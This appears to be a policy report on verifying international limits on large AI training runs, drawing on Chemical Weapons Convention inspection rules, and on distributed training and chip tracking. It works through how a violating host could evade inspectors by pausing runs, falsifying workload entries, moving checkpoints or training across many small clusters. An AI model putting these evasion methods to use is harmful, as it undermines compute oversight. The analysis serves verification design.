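The operator records what each new item contains and deposits the record in what inspectors call a mailbox, which can be a sealed box or a protected computer. The operator cannot change the entry afterwards and must keep the item available for an agreed time. If inspectors come during that time, they open the mailbox, pick items and measure them against the entries. *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification* describes how inspectors then use these measurements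 to draw statistical conclusions about the items they did not measure.

Suppose one item in ten has a false entry and inspectors measure 20 items chosen at random from a large number. The chance that the sample includes at least one false entry is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

or 88 percent. The calculation depends on the order of events. If the operator heard about the inspection first, it could make sure that every entry open to checking was correct, and the sample would no longer represent the rest. Because it has already committed itself, a few hours' notice is of much less use. It can refuse to show an item or try to alter it, but it cannot change its account to match.

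### A mailbox for computing jobs

At regular intervals, say once a day, the host of a data center would record in a mailbox which jobs each group of chips was running, what kind of work they were and how many operations they used. For a training job, the host would also record the size of the model and identify the latest checkpoint.

Much of this is commercially sensitive, but the host does not have to reveal it immediately. It could deposit a cryptographic hash of each day's entry, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the file, and keep the file until inspectors ask for it. If the host has changed even one character in the meantime, the fingerprint will no longer match.

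The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule. If a plant plans additional Schedule 2 production after its annual declaration, the state must declare it at least five days before production begins. An AI agreement could require hosts to declare large training jobs before they start, with daily entries recording what then happened.

Suppose inspectors give 24 hours' notice and arrive on day 60 of the undeclared 100-day run on ten thousand chips described above, and the host stops the run as soon as it hears. By then the mailbox contains about 58 daily entries that the host deposited before it knew of the visit. The most recent entry deserves less trust, because the host might have written it after the announcement. Stopping the run does not change the account the host has already given of what its chips were doing on all the earlier days.

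Inspectors could pick several of those days and test the host's account of them. If the host declared a permitted training job, they could ask for that day's checkpoint and compare its fingerprint with the one in the mailbox. They could then have the host load the checkpoint and repeat a short stretch of training under observation, and check whether the result matched what the host had saved at the time. ByteDance's experience suggests this is feasible, since its resumed run reproduced the earlier training error exactly on an unchanged layout of machines. Small numerical differences are likely on a different layout, so inspectors would have to agree on a tolerance beforehand.

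Inspectors could also compare the number of operations the chips can perform with the number the declared jobs required. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second carry out about 3.5 × 10²³ in a day. If the declared jobs account for only 1 × 10²³, the host has to explain the difference. It might have a good explanation, such as maintenance or a lack of customers, which inspectors could check against the site's electricity records.

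None of this works unless the host has to keep the evidence, just as a fuel plant has to keep its containers available. Saving one checkpoint a day for the one-trillion-parameter model would take 14 TB a day, or 420 TB over 30 days. Saving one every hour would take about 10,000 TB over the same period. Daily copies therefore look affordable for a host that owns ten thousand chips, but hourly copies would be a noticeable expense.

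The retention period does not have to cover the whole time between visits. If the host keeps evidence for seven days and inspectors come every 30 days on average, they can test less than a quarter of all days. But hiding a 100-day run requires false entries throughout, so every seven-day window in it contains some. A short violation could fall between the windows, but the agreement is meant to limit long training runs, which are hard to fit between them.

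### What a workload declaration cannot reveal

A deposited entry proves that the host made a certain claim on a certain day, but not that the claim was true. At a fuel plant, inspectors can weigh a container and measure the uranium in it. A finished computation leaves no comparable object, and most of the evidence for it is files that the host produced. A host that planned to cheat from the first day could deposit false entries and prepare matching records as it went.

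Repeating a stretch of training is a strong test, but inspectors can only apply it to training that the host admits to. The host could claim that the chips were answering customers' requests. That work produces no series of checkpoints, and the host could cite customers' privacy to withhold the details. Inspectors could not use electricity records to tell the two kinds of work apart, because both use a lot of power. Reinforcement learning would be especially easy to disguise, since the model spends much of its time generating text, as it does when it serves customers.

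Uncertainty about efficiency also gives the host room to hide computation. Chips run well below their rated maximum, by an amount that varies with the model and the quality of the software. Suppose the host has 10,000 chips and reports that each managed 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, when each actually managed 4 × 10¹⁴. This would hide about 8.6 × 10²² operations a day, or 8.6 × 10²⁴ over 100 days, which is close to the 10²⁵ that Wasil and colleagues give for the most powerful systems of 2024. Inspectors could reduce this uncertainty by rerunning part of a declared job and measuring its speed, but they would need enough time on the host's machines.

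Each entry also describes only one job. Several declared jobs might each stay under the compute threshold but together form a single run well above it, if each continues from the last checkpoint of the one before. To notice this, inspectors would have to compare the starting point of each job with the end of earlier ones, including jobs at the host's other sites. A mailbox also contains nothing about chips that the host never declared.

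## Challenge inspections and managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state can request a challenge inspection at any place under another member's jurisdiction or control. A similar right would let inspectors look for chips that a host never declared. Part X of the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out the procedure and gives most of its deadlines in hours. Drafters of data center rules would probably start from this text.

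No state had requested a challenge inspection by May 2006, when the US Commerce Department updated its overview of OPCW challenge inspections. Evidence on how they would work comes from the treaty text and practice inspections.

### From notification to departure

The OPCW must tell the host which site the inspectors will visit at least 12 hours before the team is due at the point of entry. The requesting state draws a perimeter around the site. The host can accept this perimeter or, within 24 hours of the team's arrival, propose another that encloses the whole requested area. The host must bring the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival. If the two sides still disagree, they can negotiate there for another 72 hours, after which the host's proposed perimeter becomes final.

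At an undeclared site, the host has to let the inspectors in no later than 108 hours after they reached the point of entry. Including the 12 hours of notice, the host has up to 120 hours, or five days, of warning. The inspection can then continue day and night for 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees, so it normally ends no later than 204 hours after notification.

A declared site has a known boundary, so there is less to negotiate. According to the Commerce Department's overview, the time limit for reaching the site is 24 hours, or 36 if the two sides agree on a different perimeter. The inspectors go in after a briefing of up to three hours.

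The table gives the latest time for each step, in hours after notification, assuming the OPCW gives the minimum notice. Where it gives two figures for a declared site, the second applies if the perimeter changes.

| Step | Declared site | Undeclared site |
|---|---|---|
| Host learns the location | 0 | 0 |
| Inspectors reach the point of entry | 12 | 12 |
| Host starts recording vehicles that leave | 24 | 24 |
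| Inspectors reach the perimeter and take over | 36 or 48 | 48 |
| Inspectors enter the site | 39 or 51 | 120 |
| Inspection ends | 123 or 135 | 204 |

A host can use nearly all of this time without breaking a rule. Tucker's *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2002) describes a workshop where 28 experts from eight countries worked through an invented case. In it, the host learned the location at 4 a.m. on a Tuesday. The first inspectors landed 13 hours later, reached the site on Thursday and waited outside the fence for three days. They entered 121 hours after the notification.

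The host might have known for a further 20 hours that inspectors were coming to some site in the country. The request names the accused state and goes to every member of the OPCW's Executive Council, and the workshop's participants thought it unrealistic to expect it to stay secret from that state.

If a training run takes five minutes to stop, that is less than a thousandth of the 120 hours. A five-day delay does less harm in chemical weapons inspections, because a chemical agent leaves traces in the vessel that produced it, while chips hold no residue of that kind. Masahiko Asada, a professor of international law, explains in a chapter of Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006) that modern equipment can find these traces even after extensive cleaning, so getting the inspectors to the right vessel matters most.

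### Securing the site

A host could empty many buildings in five days if nobody watched the exits. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country, the host must therefore start recording every vehicle that leaves the site by land, air or water, in written logs, photographs or video. When the inspectors reach the perimeter, they take over the recording and can search departing vehicles, although the host may limit how closely they look.

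A host with something to hide is unlikely to record evidence being removed from its site. According to Tucker, the OPCW regards the host's monitoring of its own exits as "utterly lacking in credibility". Trustworthy monitoring of the exits may therefore not begin until 48 hours after notification.

The inspectors work in a band up to 50 metres wide around the outside of the perimeter. There they can point instruments inward and take samples of air, soil and waste water. They may not search people entering or leaving the site, vehicles entering it, or personal passenger cars leaving it. In one trial at a commercial chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left during a change of shift, and the inspectors concentrated on tankers and large trucks carrying drums. Incriminating documents could have left in the private cars.

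This gap is tolerable for chemicals. Asada reports that the negotiators are said to have considered about one tonne of chemical a militarily significant violation. A tonne of nerve agent is hard to move in passenger cars, and making it tends to release substances that inspectors could detect in samples from the 50-metre band.

A training run is much easier to move. The 14-terabyte checkpoint of the illustrative one-trillion-parameter model fits on a single large hard drive, which could leave in an exempt car. The operator could also send the checkpoint over a network cable, and a vehicle log would not record that. The transfer would take about 19 minutes at 100 gigabits per second. Spread over a day, it would need only 1.3 gigabits per second, which might not stand out at a busy commercial site.

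*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that the parties jointly monitor the fences and gates of data centers to keep chips from leaving unnoticed, and considers this highly feasible within two years. It says joint monitoring of network traffic may also be desirable, to reduce the risk that someone improperly moves a model's weights, but doesn't work out how.

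Watching the gates would still be worthwhile, because at an undeclared site the hardware may be the violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspections of suspect sites, combined with satellite images and open sources, could find hidden clusters. But the Convention's timetable may be too slow even to catch hardware being removed. At eight chips to a server, ten thousand chips fill 1,250 servers. If two workers can disconnect and load one server in half an hour, fifty workers could clear the hall in 25 hours, well before inspectors had to be at the gate. These figures are rough, and the host would still have to explain the empty racks, the cooling plant and the power lines. But if the estimate is about right, an AI agreement would probably need reliable monitoring of the exits within hours of notification.

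The perimeter rule is also a problem for data centers. The requested perimeter has to run at least 10 metres outside any building, which makes sense for a chemical plant on its own land. But a suspect cluster might occupy one floor of a data center shared by many companies, and the perimeter would then enclose all of them. A host can also propose a larger perimeter, and the workshop's participants expected some hosts to do this to give inspectors more area to search.

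### Managed access in a hall of servers

Inside the perimeter, the inspectors and the host negotiate what the inspectors may see. The Convention lists measures the host can take to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. These measures suit a chemical plant, where the main evidence is equipment and residue, but several would have quite different effects in a data center.

The host may cover sensitive equipment, and the Annex gives computer systems as an example. Covering a control computer at a chemical plant leaves the pipes and vessels in view, but in a server hall the computers are what the inspectors came to examine. If the racks were covered, inspectors could feel the heat and hear the fans, but they couldn't count the chips or trace the network. Covers that hid only a secret chip design and left the cables and connectors visible would be easier to accept.

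The host may also log off computer systems and turn off devices that display data. Logging off a terminal keeps inspectors from seeing which jobs are running on the servers, but it doesn't stop those jobs. If an AI agreement copied this clause, a violator would not need to pause its training run to hide it.

Another measure allows the host to remove sensitive papers from offices. Most documents that would explain the purpose of a training run are electronic, so the literal equivalent would be a right to remove files before inspectors could see them. Negotiators would have to limit this right to hiding files while keeping them on site.

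When inspectors take samples, the host may restrict the analysis to whether certain listed chemicals are present. The OPCW does this with "blinding" software, which has five levels. At the highest level, the analyst gets only a yes or a no, and cannot tell whether the match was exact or whether the machine is working properly. The software also fails to report weapons agents that are not on the treaty's lists. Similarly, a program that reported only whether a set of files came from a run above the compute threshold would protect the model well, but inspectors could not investigate a surprising answer, and the program might miss a training method its designers had not foreseen.

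Random selective access lets inspectors choose a limited number of buildings or rooms to see. In the workshop's invented case, the host allowed them into five of the 15 rooms in a research laboratory, chosen by room number. If one room had contained the evidence, they would have had a one-in-three chance of picking it. Some participants considered this a misuse of the method, which works best when the buildings or rooms look alike and serve the same purpose, as storage bunkers do.

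Server racks are more like the bunkers than the laboratory. A large training run also uses many racks at once. If it used half the racks in a hall, inspectors who chose five at random would miss it only about once in 32 tries. However many racks they choose, random selection helps only if the racks still hold some evidence after the run has stopped.

In exceptional cases the host may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. One inspector can walk through a data center hall and confirm its size, but determining what the machines have been doing takes several kinds of expertise. Tucker notes that the OPCW did not recruit specialists in forensic computing in 2002, and its inspectors could examine hard disks only as far as their own knowledge allowed.

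A host that uses any of these measures must make every reasonable effort to clear up the suspicion in some other way, and to show that whatever it has covered or closed off is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift a cover partway or let the inspectors look into a room from the door. In a data center, it could show the inspectors its electricity records or repeat part of a declared training job in front of them, but neither would settle a claim that the chips were serving customers.

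The host only has to make an effort, so an inspection can end without resolving the question. But the inspectors assess in their report how much access and cooperation the host gave, so other states can see any obstruction.

National law can restrict access too. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*, the US rules for such visits, a company has four hours to consent. If it does not, the government seeks a criminal warrant. If a site has several owners and all refuse, the government would need a separate warrant for each. In a data center, one company may own the building while others own the servers. The Convention allows a host to take its constitutional obligations into account when it grants access. It forbids using them to conceal a violation, but Asada questions how effective that prohibition would be.

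### What practice inspections taught

Britain began testing challenge inspections while states were still negotiating the Convention. In June 1989 a minister told Parliament about trial inspections at military facilities (Hansard, 1989). By November 1990 the government had completed six practice inspections at its own sites over two years (Hansard, 1990). It wanted to find out whether it could demonstrate compliance while protecting its national security secrets. The government gave the negotiators in Geneva its analysis of the results in *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (United Kingdom, 1990).

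John Walker of the British Foreign Office presented the lessons at the 2002 workshop. The most encouraging was that a host can offer some access to even the most sensitive building if it prepares the site carefully. Hosts learned not to guess when they didn't know an answer, and found that being too helpful made inspectors suspect they were being led. Inspectors learned to choose their targets early, follow paper trails and ask about anything that didn't fit.

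These results are good evidence that an honest host can admit inspectors to a secret site. They are weaker evidence that inspectors can catch a dishonest host, because the British program was designed to test how a government could prove its compliance. Careful preparation also takes time, which a violator would use to hide evidence.

One British exercise showed how easily the two aims can conflict. The state that requests a challenge inspection may send an observer, and the person playing the observer had a list of intelligence to collect. The hosts confined him to a small room for the whole inspection. He then called a press conference and accused them of concealing essential information.

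In a mock inspection in Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about 75 percent of what they heard. The trials also used teams of roughly ten people, while the workshop's planners assumed a team of 30 for an industrial complex with about 50 structures.

In the workshop's invented case, the host told all its workers except the manager to stay at home. The inspectors could move around more freely, but they had almost nobody to question, and keys were hard to find. In a data center, the same order would keep away the engineers who know which jobs the machines have run and where the records are. A company could present the order as a courtesy to the inspectors. An AI agreement would have to require the host to keep named staff available.

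After 84 hours the fictional inspectors had seen at least part of every structure and had proved nothing. The participants concluded that the most an inspection could realistically find was a "whiff of cordite". They reasoned that a violator with filled chemical munitions in a building would refuse entry, because refusing does less political damage than being caught. A host that can pause a training run could instead stop the run and let the inspectors in.

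### Why more access can make agreement harder

Managed access exists because an inspection that reassures one state can make the inspected state more vulnerable. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this conflict is the main obstacle to arms control. A workable agreement must let the monitoring state see enough to detect cheating without revealing so much that the monitored state becomes easier to defeat. In some cases, no level of access meets both conditions.

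Their model divides time into short periods. In each period a state that cheats has a probability p of success, at which point everyone learns of it. If it has not yet succeeded, the other side detects the attempt with probability d. Let S be the extra value that both sides together get from keeping the agreement, and G the cheater's gain from success, compared with being caught and punished. If cheating itself costs nothing, an agreement that relies on national intelligence alone is possible only if

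[p + d(1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G

The left side is the most a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose p is 0.1 and success is worth four times S. Then 0.1 + 0.9d must be at least 0.4, so the other side needs at least a one-in-three chance of detecting cheating in each period. If its chance is only one in ten, the agreement fails.

Admitting inspectors raises the probability of detection, d, but it may also give the monitoring state an advantage in a later conflict, which changes the conditions under which each side would keep the agreement. This problem is worse if the host can pause a training run before a visit, because each visit then detects less and the verifier needs deeper access to reach the same d.

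Coe and Vaynman test the theory on cases that include Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. They conclude that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein's government, not because it had weapons to hide. Obstruction at a data center would be just as ambiguous, since it could come from a violation or from fear of how the inspections would be used.

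The model assumes that monitors may miss a violation but never accuse an innocent state. The assumption of no false accusations fits AI badly because, at a data center, an ordinary hardware failure can look like a deliberate pause, and permitted training can look like forbidden training. False accusations would make access more burdensome for honest hosts and convictions less certain.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the argument to an imagined agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor large training runs. To check a run against a threshold, a monitor might ask about chip inventories, network layout, use of the chips and the training job itself. The answers could reveal how fast the host country can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do national security work. Fearing this, the host restricts access, which leaves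 the monitor with more doubt about compliance. The monitor then demands more access, which adds to the host's fear.

Better technology doesn't necessarily break this circle, because a tool that improves monitoring may also improve espionage, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out. Daley expects AI to worsen the problem, because analysts could use it to combine harmless-looking records with satellite images, hiring data and publications to infer a laboratory's plans. A host would also have to consider what future systems might extract from records it hands over today.

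### Asking for less, or asking later

One reply is to narrow what inspectors check. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that they might examine only randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone has tampered with remote monitoring devices. Wasil and colleagues see a precedent in an arms treaty that allowed a limited number of highly structured visits, mainly for counting and verifying hardware. Such visits would reveal little about the models at a site, or about a stopped run unless the devices had recorded it and inspectors could confirm that the record was genuine.

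An information barrier is a device that examines secret data and shows only the result. In a paper for a 2010 conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the UK government described a joint project with a country that has no nuclear weapons. The device takes a measurement, compares it with criteria agreed beforehand, and displays a pass or a fail.

At a data center, a similar device could read a training log and report only whether the total number of operations exceeded the limit. The host would have to trust it not to leak anything else, and the verifier would have to trust its answer. The log would also have to be genuine, because the device would accept a false one supplied by the host. Tucker records a simpler alternative to blinding, in which inspectors do the full analysis with the host's representatives in the room. The host then sees what the inspectors learn but cannot stop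 them from remembering it.

Daley would go further and let the host check what the inspectors collected, what they kept and whom they told. He concedes that nobody has shown this can work across a whole agreement against a determined state, and existing research covers only six limited verification tasks.

A different approach is to preserve evidence first and read it later. In the 1990s, Iraq and United Nations inspectors repeatedly argued over entry to sensitive sites. *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of the British inquiry into the Iraq War, describes an arrangement that Iraq's negotiator accepted. As soon as Iraq declared a site sensitive, the chief inspector could go in with one Iraqi escort to make sure nobody moved anything or destroyed documents. The rest of the team could enter later.

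This would suit a data center well, because a log can be copied and sealed without anyone reading it. A host could encrypt the copy and divide the key so that neither side could open it alone. The two sides could then spend days negotiating which parts to examine without the evidence changing.

### Rewriting Part X for data centers

Several clauses of Part X could apply to data center inspections almost unchanged. Inspectors would still need the right to visit undeclared sites, and hosts would still have to give another explanation for anything they withheld. Random selection could work better for racks than for laboratory rooms. The Convention's ban on retaining irrelevant material addresses part of Daley's concern. Inspectors could also keep the 84-hour limit, although a large site would need a bigger team with computer specialists.

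Getting inspectors into a data center may be easier than verifying what happens inside it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers both scheduled and surprise inspections of data centers possible today. But it cites an auditing framework whose highest level combines short-notice visits with hardware tests and continuous monitoring for deception. The framework's developers consider that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

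The deadlines would have to be much shorter than the convention's. A host has no good reason to need 108 hours before anyone enters a server hall, especially if the first inspector goes in only to preserve evidence. Exit monitoring would have to cover network cables and portable storage. That would mean searching people and private cars for hard drives. Many hosts would resist this, and small drives would probably still get through. The host's rights to cover computers and log them off would need narrow limits.

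The most important addition would be an INF-style freeze on records and machine state that takes effect at notification. Besides leaving its jobs running, the host would have to switch off automatic deletion and keep all logs and checkpoints on site. If a job stopped, the host would keep the job's last checkpoint and leave its chips idle until the inspectors had examined them. Within an hour, the host would send the verifier cryptographic fingerprints of its current logs and latest checkpoints.

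A prepared violator could still stop its run and delete files in the first few minutes after notification, but doing so would violate the freeze at a known time. It would also have to produce logs that matched its power consumption and any entries it had already deposited in a mailbox. Without the freeze, stopping the run would be legal. The freeze does little about copies that left the site before the notification, and a violator with a second data center could use one of those copies to continue the run there.

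Even on the Convention's slow timetable, a challenge inspection can produce a result before a training run ends. If the OPCW gave notice on day 60 of the illustrative 100-day run, the inspection would end by about day 69, and the inspectors would have to submit a preliminary report within three days of returning to headquarters. About four weeks of the planned run would then remain, provided that someone had suspected the right site by day 60.

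## Moving a training run to another site

A host that stops a run for an inspection normally loses training time until the inspectors leave. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable for undeclared sites, that could be up to 204 hours, or eight and a half days. A host with a second data center could lose much less by continuing the run there.

An operator could move a training run by sending its saved state to an existing cluster or by carrying the chips to another building. It could also train at several sites from the start, so that an inspection of one site stops only part of the run.

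Carrying the chips to the new site is by far the slowest way to move a run. By the rough estimate given earlier, fifty workers would need 25 hours just to empty a hall of ten thousand chips. They would then have to install and cable 1,250 servers in a building with enough power and cooling. Inspectors also have a good chance of noticing missing hardware, whereas sending data would leave the chips in place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors count the chips in each data center and set up security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are.

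### Sending the saved state

The minimum time for a transfer is

time = size in bytes × 8 ÷ bandwidth in bits per second

Sending the 14-terabyte checkpoint of the illustrative one-trillion-parameter model takes about 19 minutes at 100 gigabits per second and about three hours at 10 gigabits per second. At 100 megabits per second, a speed more typical of a household, it would take 13 days. Real transfers take somewhat longer because other traffic shares the line.

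Stopping the run takes one to five minutes, and restarting it takes 10 to 30 minutes. Including the transfer, the whole move takes between half an hour and an hour on the fastest of these lines, and around three and a half hours at 10 gigabits per second. Most warning times in existing inspection regimes are longer than that. Two hours' notice is too short for the slower transfer, but a host that already keeps backups at another site would lose only the training done since the last copy.

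The new site also needs the training data. By a standard approximation, a training run takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word fragment that a language model reads). The illustrative 100-day run performs about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which corresponds to 5.8 trillion tokens, or about 23 terabytes at four bytes each. The data is larger than the checkpoint, but it does not change during the run, so the host can store it at the second site months ahead. The host could also send the data as the run needs it, at only about 22 megabits per second. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run whose participants downloaded their data in advance and replaced used portions in the background.

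The training software is small by comparison, and the host can install and test it beforehand. Only the latest weights, the optimizer state and a few small items, such as the run's position in the training data, have to be transferred at the last moment.

### The second cluster

Bandwidth is therefore unlikely to stop a large company or a state from moving a run. The company or state would need a second cluster that is idle or that it can free quickly, with about ten thousand suitable chips, a fast internal network and at least ten megawatts of power. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses prices that come to about $50,000 per chip for NVIDIA's widely used H100, including its share of the servers and network, so ten thousand would cost about $500 million. A host that left such a cluster idle in case inspectors came would roughly double its hardware bill.

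A host with several large data centers could instead interrupt other work. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the world had AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, and that the largest data centers each held about 300,000. The illustrative run would occupy about 3 percent of one of those sites. To make room, a company of that size would mostly need to decide which jobs to stop. A developer with only one cluster would have to rent a second, and that cluster's owner would then know about the sudden demand.

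How the host frees the chips also affects what a verifier could notice. If the chips had been idle, the second site's power use would rise by about ten megawatts within an hour or so of the run stopping at the first. If the run replaced other work, power use might hardly change, but customers or researchers would notice that their jobs had stopped.

Memory is a minor constraint at this scale. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 175 of them could hold the 14-terabyte training state, although the run also needs memory for intermediate results. The network is more likely to be a problem, because a data hall built to serve finished models may connect its chips only in small groups.

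A training run can resume on a cluster with fewer chips or a different make of chip. With half as many chips, a run with 40 days left would take about 80. The software would also have to divide the checkpoint differently, which ByteDance's tools do in minutes. Switching to a different make of chip may require rewriting and retesting the software, which could take much longer than the transfer if the host had not prepared for it.

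Mixing chip generations from one maker is easier. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Google researchers trained a small model on two generations of Google's chips at once. The slowest groups of chips were already 18 percent slower than the fastest, and the researchers varied the speeds further. The model still scored about as well as one trained by groups that waited for each other at every exchange.

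### Training at several sites from the start

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, which runs across several clusters, from decentralised training, which runs on machines contributed by a community. A host trying to get around inspections would probably use its own clusters, but much of the public evidence comes from community projects.

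In ordinary training, the chips combine their results after every step. Epoch AI calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters this way over typical home connections would take about 5,000 years. DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, makes the exchanges much rarer. Each site has its own copy of the model and trains it on different data for H steps. The sites then average how far their copies have moved:

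Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ₀ − θₘ)

Here M is the number of sites, θ₀ is the weights they all started from, and θₘ is site m's weights after its H steps. A second optimizer uses Δ to update the shared model, and the sites begin the next round from the result. Exchanging once every H steps reduces total traffic by a factor of H. The original experiments used values of H up to 500 with only a small loss of quality.

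Later methods also compress the updates. Lidin and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens, with at most 20 participants contributing at a time. Each participant had at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips, and the project assumed that each one's internet connection could upload at most 110 megabits per second and download at most 500. Updates were compressed more than 146-fold. After every 20 minutes of training, the participants spent 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier run that trained a 10-billion-parameter model, the figure was about 82 percent.

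The finished model scored about as well on several tests as Meta's Llama 2 model of similar size, though the two were trained on different data. By Rahman's figures, the run used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about a seventieth as many as the illustrative run. Macrocosmos, the developer of Orion-100B, has since claimed in *Orion-100B* distributed pretraining at the scale of 100 billion parameters.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google used a similar method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across its data centers in four regions of the United States, over connections of two to five gigabits per second. In a simulation of eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary training.

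Distributed training can be less efficient even when chip utilization is high, because copies of the model trained at separate sites drift apart, and averaging them wastes some of the work. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computing, and that ten thousand sites would need about six times as much computing as one. Google's researchers found no clear difference with eight groups of chips. Their models averaged 64.1 percent on benchmarks, against 64.4 percent for ordinary training, but such scores may be too coarse to show a moderate loss. The largest models in that comparison had nine billion parameters. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) write in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* that most studies compare training error and provide little evidence of how well the models perform after fine-tuning.

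Large companies can avoid most of this loss by connecting their data centers with dedicated fibre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* notes that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings and that NVIDIA tested a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft plans a network for training across distant regions. Epoch AI also estimates that a hypothetical network of 23 sites along 4,800 kilometres of fibre would slow training by at most 5 percent and add less than 1 percent to the cost of building the data centers. A host with links like these could move a checkpoint almost instantly or train at several sites with no loss of quality.

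### Inspecting one part of a distributed run

Ordinary distributed training stops everywhere if one site drops out. Google's newer method avoids this by having the sites send their updates to a central program, which merges whatever has arrived without waiting for the rest. A site that dropped out rejoins by copying the current state from another site.

The researchers tested this by repeatedly adding and removing groups of chips while training a two-billion-parameter model. They began with four groups and used as many as 16. The finished models scored about the same as those trained without the changes.

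If eight equal sites shared the illustrative run and one stopped for an 84-hour inspection, the run would lose an eighth of its capacity for three and a half days, which is less than half a day of training. The inspectors could do everything their mandate allowed at that site without noticeably delaying the run. But each site normally holds a full copy of the model, so a host trying to hide evidence would have to remove it from all eight sites.

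### MIRI's simulation and its memory limit

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organization, has drafted an agreement under which states would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Rahman, who works there, used a simulation to test whether a violator could train a large model on many smaller clusters. He assumed that the connections ran at 100 megabits per second and that each run could last at most about two years.

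The simulation first reduces the operation count to account for the inefficiency of distributed training, which gives the equivalent amount of training at a single site. It then reduces the count again because a small site can hold only a small model, and training a small model on a very large amount of data uses computing inefficiently.

| Equivalent training at one site (operations) | Small sites needed | Hardware cost | After the discount for model size |
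|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵, the scale of Llama 3's largest model | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

A violator could therefore pass the lower thresholds cheaply, but its money would buy much less at the highest ones. With 625 sites, training would take about twenty times as many operations as an efficient single-site run would need to produce a model of the same quality. Rahman considers the discount for model size too harsh in moderate cases, because developers often deliberately train small models for longer to make them cheaper to use.

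Rahman extrapolated the results for hundreds of sites. He fitted the main efficiency estimates to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters, then extended them to up to 250 times more copies. He assumes that efficiency falls further at larger scales, but also that the violator has enough fresh training data. It seems fairly safe to conclude that distributed training can cross a threshold of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ operations, but the exact costs at 10²⁶ are much less certain.

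MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), an April post that summarized the research, proposed registering clusters by memory as well as by computing power. Fifty of NVIDIA's older A100 chips stay below the computing limit but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, enough for a much larger model than 16 H100s can hold. The new limit would be 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s, which is enough to train a model with about 91 billion parameters at 14 bytes per parameter.

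MIRI wrote that the change closes the loophole and nearly doubles the violator's costs. Rahman's full paper, published in May, is more cautious. For a run of 10²⁵ operations, it estimates that costs would rise by roughly 50 percent and that the violator would need about five times as many sites to train a model of equal quality. It also says that evasion would still be possible. A state could easily pay about $46 million instead of $31 million. The additional sites may matter more, since each needs equipment, electricity and staff who could reveal the violation.

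MIRI expects whistleblowers to be a serious risk for a violator because technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites. But by Rahman's own figures, 34 sites are enough for 10²⁵ operations without the memory limit, and a small, loyal crew could maintain them.

Some sceptics think trying to control computing is futile. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Mueller's argument that governments would need total control over distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best. Epoch AI estimated that, at the end of 2025, the largest internet-based training runs had used about a thousandth of the computing of the largest ordinary ones. The internet-based runs were growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold at the frontier. Epoch AI doubted that community projects could gather enough chips to catch up this decade, though a state that already owns the chips would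 not face that limit.

### Counting every chip

To find out where a run could move, the verifier needs to know where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centers, partly because distributed training allows many sites to work as one data center. Inspectors would locate existing chips and then monitor them, along with the few factories that make new ones.

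A chip inventory is especially useful against distributed training, which needs more chips than training at one site, but it would have to be nearly complete. Missing 1 percent of the world's stock, as estimated by Epoch AI, would leave 157,000 H100-equivalents unaccounted for, enough for 15 runs of the illustrative size. Clusters below a registration threshold create a similar gap even when their owners follow the rules.

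Chips that report their own location would make the inventory easier to maintain. Rahman describes a method that measures how long a chip takes to respond to servers at known locations, which gives its maximum distance from each server. Current chips do not do this, and many cannot be upgraded to do it. Old chips would remain a problem for years, particularly if violators can combine them with newer ones.

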